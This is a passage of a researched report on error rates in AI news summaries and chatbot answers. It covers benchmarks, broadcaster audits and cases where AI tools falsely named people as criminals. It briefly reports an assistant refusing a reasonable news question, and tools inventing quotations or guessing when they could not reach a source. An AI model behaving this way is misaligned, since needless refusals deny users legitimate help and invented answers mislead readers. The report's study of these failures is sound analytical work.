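estimate = hand-marked error rate + λ × (judge's rate on all claims − judge's rate on the sample)

The value of λ depends on how closely the judge's marks follow the human ones. For example, people might find errors in 6% of the sampled claims, while the judge flags 10% of the same sample and 8.75% of all claims. If λ is 0.4, the estimate is then 5.5%. In Fiedler's simulations, this method held up better than the simple correction as judge quality fell.

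## Error rates when the source is supplied

A model given the whole article has details it would otherwise have to guess, such as a defendant's plea, but it can still misread the article or add to it. In published tests of this easier task, the share of outputs with an error ranged from about 3% to almost 80%. Much of that range comes from differences in how researchers built and scored the tests.

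The highest error rates come from the oldest study, in which Maynez and colleagues had four systems write one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. Three annotators checked each summary against its article. In 73% to 79% of the machine summaries, and in 77% of those written by the BBC's own journalists, all three agreed that at least one word was unsupported.

The count of errors in the BBC's own summaries overstates the journalists' mistakes because of how the dataset was built. Each summary is the article's introductory sentence, which the dataset's makers separated from the text below it. A journalist who gives someone's full name in the introduction may not repeat it further down, and then the remaining text doesn't support it. The systems were trained on about 204,000 such pairs, which taught them to add details that the article lacked. A fairer comparison counts only the summaries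 that misrepresented something in the article, which were 17% to 20% of the machine summaries and 7% of the BBC's. A newsroom that trained or tested a summarising tool on its own introductions would have the same problem with unsupported details.

### Vectara's rankings

Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting and correcting hallucinations, has ranked models on summarising since 2023. In late 2025 it replaced its 1,000 test texts with more than 7,700 new ones, some as long as 32,000 tokens, because the top models' scores had become too close together. Vectara tells every model to use only the passage, infer nothing and keep the summary to a fifth of the passage's length or less. The summaries are scored from 0 to 1 by Vectara's own detector, HHEM, not by people, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

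When the new ranking launched, Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. The far more capable Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Newer models have since overtaken these, but it is still unclear why the stronger models did worse. Models that reason at length may add inferences of their own, which the instruction forbids, or HHEM may wrongly flag more of their accurate summaries.

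With so many texts, random variation moves a rate by less than one percentage point either way, so errors by the detector matter more. The free version of HHEM was among the weaker detectors that Tamber and colleagues compared, but Vectara uses a commercial version for the ranking. If the commercial version catches 80% of faulty summaries and wrongly flags 3% of Gemini 3 Pro's sound ones, the standard correction for a detector's mistakes gives a true error rate of about 14%. If it catches the same share but wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones, the true rate is about 5%. To find out which is closer, someone would have to check a sample of Gemini 3 Pro's summaries by hand.

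The ranking is also only partly based on news. The texts cover ten subjects, including law, politics and sport, and Vectara classes about half the texts as high complexity, including a page from a computer chip's technical manual. Models made more errors on complex texts and on longer ones, so a short court report may be easier than the average text. Vectara leaves refusals out of the hallucination rate and publishes the share of texts that each model summarised. Both numbers matter to a newsroom, because a model that refused to summarise reports of violent crime could have a low error rate and still be useless for court reporting.

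Vectara runs a second ranking, which covers summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of data. It uses FaithJudge, the judge model that is given human-marked examples before it marks an output. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) shows a selection of twelve models, with error rates from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Qwen2.5-72B. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model, came third with 9.8%, compared with 15.9% for GPT-4o. Reasoning doesn't seem to be a disadvantage on this ranking, though the two rankings include different models.

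FaithJudge's error rates are hard to correct for false alarms. It wrongly flagged 13% of the sound summaries in FaithBench, which consists of difficult cases. At that rate, it would flag about 13% of outputs even from a model that made no mistakes, but it flagged only 6.3% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Its false alarm rate must therefore be lower on ordinary outputs, but the FaithBench result doesn't show how much lower.

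### Model summaries against human ones

The rankings compare models with each other, whereas Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, compared newer models with people. They took human-written summaries from five datasets and had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models summarise the same material. One dataset, DiverseSumm, contains news, with several articles per summary. The others contain Chinese novels, scientific material and European Union law.

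Three people rated the six summaries of each text without knowing who or what had written them. They scored each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including faithfulness, and then ranked all six. They ranked the human summary above the model's in 66% to 90% of cases, depending on the model and the dataset. Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on average for informativeness and faithfulness. For coherence, summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the human ones.

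Liu and colleagues think this split explains why some earlier studies found model summaries at least as good as human ones. Those studies often asked people which summary they preferred overall, and people can prefer a fluent summary even if it leaves things out.

The researchers also checked the summaries against outside sources, using FActScore and three similar automatic methods. Human summaries scored higher than the models' summaries on all four, by 0.04 to 0.13 on average. Checking against outside sources is fairer to human writers, who often add true background that the article lacks. When the researchers used the source text alone, human summaries fell below the models' average on a dataset of science writing for general readers, where the instructions had invited explanations of technical terms. On the news dataset, they stayed at or above the models' average.

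This is good evidence that models from early 2026 still summarised less faithfully than people did, but weaker evidence about how often they got a news story wrong. A half-point lead on a five-point scale could come from many small errors or a few severe ones, and the averages mix news with novels and law. Outside sources are also of little use for a minor court case that only one paper covered.

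### Questions about the TikTok case

The human advantage was clearest for claims that needed reasoning or combined several parts of the source. Reporters need this kind of work when they ask a model questions about a set of documents, which is the task Hagar and colleagues tested.

The researchers collected 300 documents on the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers. They wrote five questions, ranging from a broad request for the main arguments for a ban to a narrow request for the arguments in one Supreme Court case, point by point, with testimony, data and page numbers. They asked each question with 10, 100 and 300 documents loaded to see whether the amount of material mattered.

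ChatGPT, running GPT-5, and Google's NotebookLM searched the documents for relevant passages. NotebookLM also attaches citations to its answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro processed all the documents at once, about 923,000 tokens for the full set. ChatGPT accepted at most 100 documents, so it was not tested in the largest condition.

One of the researchers then checked all the answers sentence by sentence. Of the 40 answers, 12 (30%, with a 95% interval of roughly 18% to 45%) contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 13% for NotebookLM (2 of 15 answers) and 40% each for ChatGPT and Gemini.

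The paper is inconsistent about how many answers ChatGPT and Gemini gave. The methods section lists 10 for ChatGPT and 15 for Gemini, which fits the limit on documents, but the results section reverses these numbers. Either way, 40% of each tool's answers were faulty (4 of 10 and 6 of 15). The error counts suggest that the methods section is right. Faulty answers contained an average of 4 hallucinations for Gemini, 3 for NotebookLM and 1.5 for ChatGPT. If Gemini gave six faulty answers and ChatGPT four, the total across the three tools is 36 hallucinations, and the five that the researchers called "alarming" make up 14%, as reported. If the numbers are reversed, the total is 31 and the five make up 16%.

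Hagar and colleagues conclude that the choice of tool matters more than the wording of the question, and they credit NotebookLM's citations for its better result. They may well be right. ChatGPT and Gemini both made errors on a question about two named documents, however many other documents were loaded, and NotebookLM handled it more reliably. But the sample is small: NotebookLM made errors in 2 of 15 cases and the other two tools in 10 of 25. If all the tools were equally reliable, a difference at least this large would occur about 15% of the time (by Fisher's exact test). The tools also differ in too many ways to single out citations as the cause. Hagar and colleagues describe their findings as directional.

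### Attribution loss and other overconfident readings

The kinds of error are more useful than the rates. The tools seldom invented people or numbers. Most errors were interpretations that the documents didn't support, and these interpretations took two main forms.

In one type of error, the tool described a document in ways that nothing in it justified, such as calling an article "written for a general audience" or a filing "intended for legal practitioners". The questions may have encouraged some of this, since one asked for a summary of the discussion in the "top 5 comprehensive documents", which practically requires the tool to characterise its sources.

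The other kind of error was attribution loss. The tool presented a senator's opinion at a hearing as a fact about the dangers of TikTok, and it presented a source's worries, quoted in a news article, as its own assertions. Sometimes it hedged with a phrase like "is seen as" without saying whose view it was. A reporter reading this can't judge whether the speaker is credible, or even tell that the claim came from a speaker.

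Summaries that state a person's claim as fact are hard to catch. A checker who compares names, dates and figures with the source will find them all correct. A judge model may also accept the sentence, since the source contains the same words, although it attributes them to someone. Court reports are especially prone to this error because they consist largely of one side's allegations. For example, a summary may state that a man threatened a shop assistant when the report says that a prosecutor alleged it and the man denied it.

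Other errors were cruder. In one answer, ChatGPT presented the proposed ban as American retaliation for Chinese policy, which the document it cited never mentions. Several hallucinations contained made-up quotations. Hagar and colleagues play down fabrication in their conclusions, and most of the 36 errors were of another kind, but a newspaper would treat even one invented quotation as serious. The researchers rated half of the hallucinations moderate, meaning clearly false but plausible. Moderate and alarming hallucinations together made up 23 of the 36.

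Errors also came in clusters. The 36 errors appeared in only 12 of the 40 answers, but about 24 answers would have contained at least one if the errors had fallen at random. An editor who finds one unsupported statement in an answer can therefore expect more in the same answer and has reason to check the rest closely.

### Rewriting finished articles

In *Balancing Engagement and Polarization*, Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan (2025) trained a small open model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, to rewrite *New York Times* articles to be more engaging without making them more partisan. They read all 983 rewritten articles in their evaluation set and found factual hallucinations in about 3%. Of all the articles, 0.75% contradicted known facts, and another 2.25% contained details that they could not confirm from public sources.

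In one contradicted example, the original article was about federal agents in Portland. The rewrite added that President Nixon had sent troops to Kent State in 1971, but the shootings there took place in 1970, and Ohio's governor, not Nixon, had deployed the National Guard. Another rewrite described a 2012 Supreme Court ruling in a housing case, but the parties had settled before the court could hear it.

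The unconfirmed details included a 35-year-old woman who does not appear in the original and a lost boy reunited with his parents during protests in Hong Kong. Another concerned Weight Watchers, which had dismissed staff over Zoom. In the original article supplied to the model, the company's finance chief declined to say how many people had lost their jobs in the calls, but the rewrite put the layoffs at nearly 9,000, about half the workforce.

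The 3% rate is far below Hagar's 30%, even though the model is small, but it covers only false or unverifiable facts about the world. A rewrite can be unfaithful in other ways. For example, the original Weight Watchers article reports in paraphrase that a dismissed employee would have preferred a private conversation with her boss. The rewrite turns this into a direct quotation, adds the words "not a cold script over Zoom", and gives her a trembling voice. In their discussion of the article, Cheng and colleagues object only to the number of layoffs. Another of their models, trained for engagement alone, likewise put quotation marks around a historian's paraphrased remarks about President Trump. The error rate could be well above 3% under a newspaper's rules on quotations.

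### Why the percentages don't compare

| Test | What the rate counts | What makes it an error | Who marks it | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | One-sentence summaries | A word the article doesn't support | Three annotators, who must agree | 73–79% |
| Vectara, late 2025 | Summaries | An HHEM score below 0.5 | A detector | 3.3% for the best model, 13.6% for Gemini 3 Pro |
| Hagar and colleagues | Answers to questions | Any unsupported statement, including interpretation | One researcher | 30% |
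| Cheng and colleagues | Rewritten articles | A false or unverifiable fact about the world | The researchers | About 3% |

All four count whole texts, but the texts differ in length. If each claim has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a summary with five claims has about a 5% chance of containing an error, and an article with 40 claims has a 33% chance. The same outputs can therefore have a low error rate per claim and a high one per article. Because errors cluster, as they did in the TikTok answers, the real share of faulty articles would be lower than this calculation gives, so converting one kind of rate into the other requires the marked texts.

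Strictness can matter as much as length, because the same sentence could fail one test and pass another. Suppose the full report of the Northfield case includes the sentence "The prosecutor said Marsh broke a window", and a model's summary reads "Daniel Marsh, who broke a window at the pharmacy, denies burglary". For Marsh, who has pleaded not guilty, this is the most damaging sentence in the summary. Hagar and colleagues would count it as attribution loss. Cheng and colleagues would probably let it pass, since the broken window is in the original and no public record contradicts it. HHEM would give it a score that could fall on either side of 0.5.

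A newsroom choosing between two tools should give both the same articles, instructions and length limit, and have the same people mark the results without knowing which tool produced them. The strictness of the attribution rule will affect both error rates, but the same rule will apply to both tools.

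## Error rates when the system has to find the news itself

People who ask a chatbot about the news rarely supply an article, so the system has to find one. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest tests of this task and published it in October 2025. They found a significant problem in 45% of answers, but fewer than half of those answers had a significant problem with accuracy.

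### The broadcasters' test

For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. The questions came from audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" The broadcasters ran the test between 24 May and 10 June 2025, using the free versions with default settings. Each broadcaster began every question with a request to use that broadcaster's reporting where possible. Those that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks for the test.

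Journalists marked 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They checked accuracy, quotations, sourcing, context, whether opinions were clearly presented as such, and whether the assistant had attributed to the broadcaster opinions it had not expressed. An inaccuracy was "significant" if it could materially mislead a reader. Significant issues were most common in sourcing (31% of answers), followed by accuracy, including the accuracy of quotations (20%), and missing context (14%). Counting minor issues as well, 81% of answers had at least one issue.

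An answer with no link to a specific page counted as a significant sourcing failure, so an answer could be right in every detail and still be part of the 45%. This matters most for Gemini, as the study's counts show:

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | General accuracy | Quotations (answers that had them) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 11% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 4% |
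| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 11% |

Gemini had by far the worst total but the fewest significant errors of general accuracy. It gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. Without Gemini, the overall figure drops from 45% to about 34%, and the sourcing figure from 31% to 18%. Missing links are a real fault because readers can't check an answer without them, but they are different from factual errors such as a wrong death toll.

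The choice of questions also affects the overall error rate. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue. The rate was 47% for answers about the Myanmar earthquake's death toll, which kept changing as reports came in.

### Altered and invented quotations

Of the 2,709 answers, 1,053 contained a direct quotation, and 12% of those had a significant problem with a quotation. A Perplexity answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham had an altered quotation and invented ones. It quoted Sharon Graham, general secretary of the Unite union, on "drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000". In the BBC article it cited, Graham had said "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000". The answer also included a statement from a city council spokesperson about support for affected staff. The BBC could not find those words in the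 cited article or anywhere else.

Graham's quotation kept its meaning, although a newspaper would still have to correct it. Perplexity changed the meaning of another quotation. The German broadcaster ZDF had quoted the European Parliament as saying that the criteria for joining the European Union "are not up for negotiation", but Perplexity wrote that the criteria "remain unmet" and omitted the parliament's name. In an answer about Ukraine's minerals deal, ChatGPT quoted the words correctly but attributed them to President Zelensky, although the cited article had correctly attributed them to the economy minister.

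### Two rounds at the BBC

The BBC had run a similar test on its own in December 2024. In the BBC's results, the share of answers with any significant issue fell from 51% in that test to 37% in the later one, and the share with significant accuracy issues fell from 31% to 25%.

The first fall is too large to be chance, but the second could be chance. With 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, the 95% interval for the change in the rate of accuracy errors runs from a fall of 13 points to a rise of about one. Accounting for multiple answers to the same question would widen that interval. Most of the improvement came from Gemini, whose rate fell from 46% to 25%. ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve on accuracy.

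The BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free ones in the second, which would hide some progress. But organisers had to settle the second round's questions further ahead, so fewer were about stories that were still developing. Those stories are the hardest for assistants, so having fewer of them would exaggerate progress.

Assistants refused 3% of questions in the BBC's first round, but only 0.5% (17 of 3,113) across all the broadcasters in 2025, including extra questions that some of them added. The BBC's own count fell from 13 refusals, 12 of them by Gemini, to one. The EBU also cites tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, in which chatbots failed to respond to 31% of prompts in August 2024 and to none a year later. NewsGuard linked the change to web search and found that the chatbots repeated false claims more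 often as they stopped declining to answer.

Some refusals are unwarranted, so having fewer of them is not bad in itself. Copilot, for example, declined to explain one of Norway's biggest news stories, apparently because it involved abuse, although the question was reasonable. Fewer refusals are a problem when the search finds nothing useful and the assistant answers anyway. A Georgian broadcaster's website had nothing on whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and Perplexity concluded from this that, according to the broadcaster, he had not.

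### Tracing an excerpt to its article

In March 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested whether AI search tools could identify the source of a news excerpt (*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, Columbia Journalism Review). The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and gave an excerpt from each article to eight tools, making 1,600 queries. They asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They used only excerpts for which Google returned the original article in its first three results, so the task was easy for an ordinary search engine.

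The tools got more than 60% of the queries wrong, according to Fortune (2025). Government Technology reports that Perplexity did best, with incorrect information in 37% of its answers, while the error rate was 67% for ChatGPT Search and 94% for Grok 3.

These are error rates for identifying a source. A tool could fail to name the article behind an excerpt and still correctly answer a question about the events in it, so Grok 3's 94% doesn't mean that nearly everything it wrote about the news was false. Some of the publishers blocked the tools' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. A tool that couldn't reach an article should have declined to answer, but most guessed.

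The paid tools Perplexity Pro and Grok 3 identified slightly more articles correctly than the free Perplexity and Grok 2, but also made more errors, according to TechSpot. This can happen if a paid tool attempts more of the queries. A tool that declined more queries was not necessarily more reliable. One tool answered only 96 of its queries, and 66 of those answers were completely wrong.

The researchers also found that the tools invented some links and linked to copies of articles on other websites instead of the originals. Licensing deals between some publishers and the AI companies did not ensure that the tools cited those publishers correctly.

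### Google's AI Overviews

Many people now see model-written answers without choosing to use a chatbot. Google places summaries called AI Overviews above its search results, and 2.5 billion people a month use them, according to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026). The EBU considered including AI Overviews in its study but found that Google often showed none for questions about current news.

For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches from the United States over 40 days in March and April 2026. Google returned an AI overview for 13.7% of all searches but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. The researchers used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, to split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each with the full text of the pages its overview cited.

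The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims:

| Result | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No cited page mentioned the claim | 7.0% | The ticket company AXS sells tickets for the Coachella festival |
| A cited page contradicted it | 2.7% | The Artemis II spacecraft orbits the Moon (the cited page describes a loop around it without entering orbit) |
| The cited pages disagreed with each other | 1.4% | Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* came out in 2024 (one page gives 2023) |

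These figures measure faithfulness to the cited pages, and only the second group comes close to a count of plain errors.

The researchers did not collect social media pages, which overviews often cite. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the 11.0% would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also inflate the figure. Google took temperatures from live data, and the cited page often showed new temperatures by the time the researchers saved it. Only 48% of claims in the climate category passed, compared with 94% in politics.

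The overviews contained about 13 claims each, and 58% of the overviews the researchers could check had at least one unsupported claim. If the unsupported claims had been spread randomly, about 78% of these overviews would have had at least one, so the claims were concentrated in fewer overviews. The errors in the TikTok answers were clustered in the same way.

Xu and colleagues found little connection between how credible the cited pages were and how faithfully the overview reported them, so better sources would not necessarily help. Their sample represents news in general only loosely, because about half the searches were about sport and another 15% about entertainment.

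### Four ways to get the news wrong

Suppose someone asks how the man accused of the Northfield pharmacy burglary pleaded. The search may find a report about a different burglary, or one about the right man written before the hearing. It may find the right report, but the model may misread it. Or the answer may give the correct plea but credit it to the BBC, when only the local paper sent a reporter.

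*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* tested six chatbots in February 2026 on 2,100 questions about details in BBC News articles published the same day, in six languages. The chatbots gave 1,497 wrong answers out of 12,600. In 39% of these, the search had found no adequate source. In another 33%, it had found a page on the right subject with different details. In only 3%, the chatbot had the right page but misread it. These shares are approximate because three language models sorted the errors by majority vote, and all three agreed on just over half.

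Chatbots can make errors by relying on the wrong page. A BBC Hindi article reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but chatbots answered 10% to 12%, based on English-language pages. An editor can't detect this kind of error by checking the answer against the cited page, as Xu and colleagues did, because the two agree. This kind of error was worst in Hindi, where chatbots got 79% of questions right, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages, and cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet.

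Assistants sometimes present old information as current. Weeks after Pope Francis died in April 2025, three of the assistants in the EBU's test still named him as pope. Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of his death. When the BBC asked about bird flu, Copilot cited a 2006 article and said a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Old information accounted for 2% of errors in the 2026 test, but the researchers think they undercounted it because many date mix-ups fell under "different details".

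ChatGPT can find the right source and still misreport it. It told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024. Both numbers are in the source, but scientists had been able to study only 29 of the events in detail, and the 25 were among those 29. A reader of ChatGPT's version would conclude that climate change played a part in about 11% of the events, when it did in 86% of those studied. ChatGPT also misreported the timing of a police investigation that followed a quashed murder conviction, though the BBC article it cited gave the timing clearly.

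Gemini sometimes attributed claims to the wrong outlet. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked it about fires in Los Angeles, it attributed its explanation to CBC News, but none of the five sources it listed were from CBC. It also named the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the critics of Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, when SVT had only reported what critics said. The second error is a form of attribution loss that also assigns the critics' opinion to the journalists who reported it.

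Web search still helps far more than it hurts. Without it, the chatbots in the 2026 test scored 31 to 46 percentage points lower on questions about the United States and Canada.

### Newer models

The EBU tested ChatGPT with GPT-4o and Gemini with 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI and Google have since released much stronger models. No one appears to have repeated the EBU or Tow Center tests with models from 2026, but two other studies cover similar questions.

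In the BBC News test, which used multiple-choice questions with five options, the best chatbot, Gemini 3 Flash, got 95.6% right, and GPT-5 got 85.0%. On one day in April, the researchers also asked the questions without the options, and accuracy across the six chatbots fell from 87% to about 71%. People who ask about the news don't get a list of possible answers, so the lower figure is probably closer to what they experience. That figure includes GPT-4o-mini, which was already old and did worst.

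The chatbots did much worse when a question contained a false detail. The researchers changed one detail in questions about real events and added "insufficient information" to the answer options. For example, an article said that one organisation had found 53% of a policy plan under way or complete, and the altered question credited the figure to another. Accuracy fell to 70% for Grok 4 and to 19% for GPT-5, which accepted the false detail 64% of the time. The test used only 100 such questions per chatbot, but people often misremember the news and may include their mistakes in their questions. For example, a user who asks what sentence the Northfield burglar received is assuming that there was a conviction.

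*NewsBench* asked four models 3,135 political questions in May 2026. The models could search the web and had instructions to say when they were uncertain. A judge model then checked their answers for false claims.

| Model | Answers with a false claim | Claims per answer | Average share of claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8.9% | 13.9 | 0.85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.6% | 11.5 | 3.07% |
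| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.1% | 17.0 | 4.30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 42.9% | 19.0 | 3.62% |

In the EBU's test, journalists found at least a minor inaccuracy, excluding quotations, in 48% of answers. All four newer models had lower rates, and GPT-5.5's was far lower. This suggests progress, but the two tests used different questions and graders, and *NewsBench* ran the models at high reasoning settings that free users may not get.

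The ranking is also uncertain because the judge was itself built on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, so it may share some of GPT-5.5's mistaken beliefs and fail to flag them. It also tended to mark true claims as false. Even the human experts often disagreed about what was false (Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.39), largely over how strictly to read phrases like "most states". The results are good evidence that false claims remain common in some current systems, but weaker evidence that one model is five times as reliable as another.

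### The broadcasters' interest

The organisations behind the EBU study are in dispute with the companies whose products they assessed. The study calls for publishers to have more control over their content and for regulators to act. One participant, CBC/Radio-Canada, is suing OpenAI over copyright with other media organisations. Journalists from CBC/Radio-Canada and the other participants judged answers that often drew on their own employers' work.

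Hiding the assistants' names prevented journalists from favouring one company, but they could still have judged all the assistants harshly. Journalists at some broadcasters do seem to have been stricter than at others, as the share of answers with significant accuracy issues ranged from 8% at one broadcaster to 40% at another. Differences between languages could explain some of that range. The study doesn't report how often two journalists agreed on the same answer, which would have helped to separate the effect of strictness from that of language.

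On the other hand, the later checks probably lowered the figures. Each broadcaster's project team checked whether the evidence supported each significant issue. The study does not describe a similar review of answers that journalists had passed, so the process could remove false alarms but would not catch errors the journalists had missed.

An outside study, *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026), found that source articles fully supported 82.8% of the sentences in AI news summaries and contradicted 2.5%. It concludes that such summaries are more accurate than earlier manual audits suggested. But the browsers were summarising articles they already had, so they avoided the search step, which causes most of the errors. The university researchers who ran the BBC News test did examine answers that depend on search, and they found many errors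 despite having no stake in the broadcasters' case. The broadcasters' interest is a better reason to doubt their judgements about tone and context than their reports of clear factual errors, such as Copilot getting the pope wrong.

### Asking for a particular outlet

In the EBU's test, the American broadcaster NPR began its questions with "Use NPR sources where possible", which few people would do. The EBU suspects that this wording encouraged Gemini to write "according to" the broadcaster whether or not it had found anything there. Gemini made incorrect or uncheckable claims of this type in 54% of its answers, compared with at most 4% for any other assistant. Nobody ran the same questions without the request, so its effect is unknown. Gemini's 72% for sourcing is therefore a poor estimate of what an ordinary user would see.

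The request to use a broadcaster's reporting explains less about accuracy. It should not make an assistant more likely to get a date wrong, and the journalists did not mark answers down for using other sources. Xu and colleagues also found contradicted claims in answers to ordinary searches that named no outlet.

Lifting the blocks probably made the test easier than everyday use. In the BBC News test, where the usual restrictions applied, most of the chatbots got the BBC's news from other sources. Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC and GPT-5 cited it in 0.2% of answers, though Grok 4 cited it in 28.5%.

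### How often do people get it wrong?

None of these tests had journalists answer the same questions. The researchers wanted to include human readers in the BBC News test but could not organise it in the hours available each day. The error rates can therefore be used to compare the systems with each other, but not with people.

The closest comparison with human error rates comes from research on newspapers. For *Accuracy Matters* (2005), the journalism scholar Scott Maier asked people who had been sources for local news and feature stories in American newspapers to check those stories. They found errors in 61% of the stories, a higher share than the 48% of assistants' answers with at least a minor inaccuracy.

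The two studies checked accuracy differently, so their figures don't show that the assistants are more accurate than newspapers. Maier's respondents knew the events first-hand and could object to emphasis as well as facts, while the EBU's journalists had to rely largely on published reports. If an assistant repeated a mistake from one of those reports, the journalist might well have marked the answer correct. The newspaper stories were also original reporting, which is harder than restating a published article. Maier's figure does show that zero errors is not the normal human standard.

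Comparing assistants with journalists is fairer when it covers one kind of error at a time. Wrong ages and misspelt names are common in newspapers too, but a reporter can be sacked for making up a statement from a council spokesperson, and assistants do this in normal use. To get a useful baseline, researchers could give journalists the same questions, a search engine and a time limit, then mix their answers with the assistants' before anyone marks them.

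In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard compared chatbots with ordinary web search, the alternative for most readers, by putting 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots mostly debunked the false claims and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above the search results did worse (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*).

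The different kinds of falsehood help explain the gap between this result and GPT-5's 19% on altered questions. State propaganda spreads widely, so fact-checkers write about it and a search can find their work. Nobody publishes a fact-check of a detail that one user has misremembered, or of a wrong plea in a burglary case.

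## Names, charges, verdicts and quotations in crime and court stories

Large tests of AI news answers mix crime with politics, sport and weather and give no separate error rate for court stories. Most of the evidence comes from individual cases where somebody noticed a false statement and complained. In some of these cases, enough is known about the source material to work out what probably went wrong.

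### The wrong person

In 2025 the *Sydney Morning Herald* ran a story about the killing of Cheryl Grimmer, a three-year-old who went missing in 1970. The alleged murderer had been named in parliament, where speakers are protected from defamation claims. The *Herald* credited a graphic designer for the story's illustration, and Google's AI summary presented the designer as the alleged murderer, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). Google quickly corrected the error.

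The credit line is the most likely cause. Without the page layout, an illustrator's credit or a reporter's byline may be just a name a few lines from the word "murder". If that is what happened, the search found the right article, but the model confused the roles of the people in it.

Hoodline, an American local news site, made a similar mistake with a real murder case in San Mateo County, California. The office of the county's district attorney, or chief prosecutor, posted on X about a man accused of killing a woman whose body was still missing. Hoodline reported that the district attorney was the accused. Techdirt's *AI Sludge Local News Site Hoodline Falsely Accuses San Mateo DA* credits a Bluesky user with the explanation that the software had joined the account's name, "San Mateo County District Attorney", to the defendant's name, which began the post. Together they look like a job title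 and its holder's name.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 825* attributes the error to a misread press release instead. Techdirt's explanation is more convincing because the article put the title and the defendant's name together in that order. A quick search would have shown that the district attorney was Stephen Wagstaffe. The article also said that the district attorney's own office helped arrest him. Techdirt's writer, who lives in the county, noticed the conflict of interest but at first assumed that another district attorney had taken over the case.

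Martin Bernklau had reported on trials in Tübingen, in southern Germany, for decades before turning to culture writing. In 2024 he typed his name and town into Microsoft's Copilot to see how his articles were doing. According to heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*, Copilot said he was 54, had been accused of abusing children, and had confessed in court and shown remorse. In a German television report on the video platform alugha, Bernklau says it also described him as a 37-year-old drug addict who had escaped and taken a hostage. Copilot gave his real address and telephone number, with directions to his home.

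The two ages suggest that Copilot was combining details about more than one defendant. Heise online reports that all the crimes came from cases Bernklau had covered, so many of the details may have been true of somebody else.

Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024), an article by the computing lecturer Simon Thorne, traces the error to the training data, in which Bernklau's name often appeared near accounts of crimes. Such associations can mislead a model, but Copilot also used results from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, as a guest on the television programme pointed out. It may have had Bernklau's articles in its input and mistaken the byline for the defendant's name. Thorne thinks a permanent fix would mean removing Bernklau's name from the articles in the training data, but if the fault lay in reading search results, labelling the byline as a byline might be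 enough.

Bernklau found it hard to get the answers corrected. Prosecutors turned down his criminal complaint because, heise online reports, no real person counted as the author. After Bavaria's data protection office contacted Microsoft, the accusations disappeared but returned three days later. By September 2024, according to Nieman Lab, Microsoft had set up an automatic reply that explained the hallucination and cleared him. According to an undated Australian interview on Dailymotion, searches for his name had stopped returning anything, which would also hide his genuine work. A lawyer had warned him that going to court would be expensive and the outcome uncertain. In the latest account, *AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes*, Ibrahim (2026) writes that Bernklau's attempt at legal action "initially failed".

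Summaries sometimes link a person to a criminal case only because they share a name with someone involved. In July 2023 Jeffrey Battle sued Microsoft in Maryland, alleging that Bing's AI summaries had merged him with Jeffrey Leon Battle, who was convicted of seditious conspiracy (Akin Gump's *Microsoft Faces Defamation Lawsuit in Maryland* (2023)). Each source can be accurate in such a case, because the error comes from treating two men as one. A judge model that checked each claim separately would therefore find a source for all of them.

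Other false accusations are harder to trace. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google over a search summary that called him a sex offender, according to the OECD's *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation* (2026). The American activist Robby Starbuck is also suing the company over false accusations that include sexual assault, according to the OECD's *Google Faces Defamation Lawsuit Over AI-Generated Falsehoods* (2026).

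### A murder that never happened

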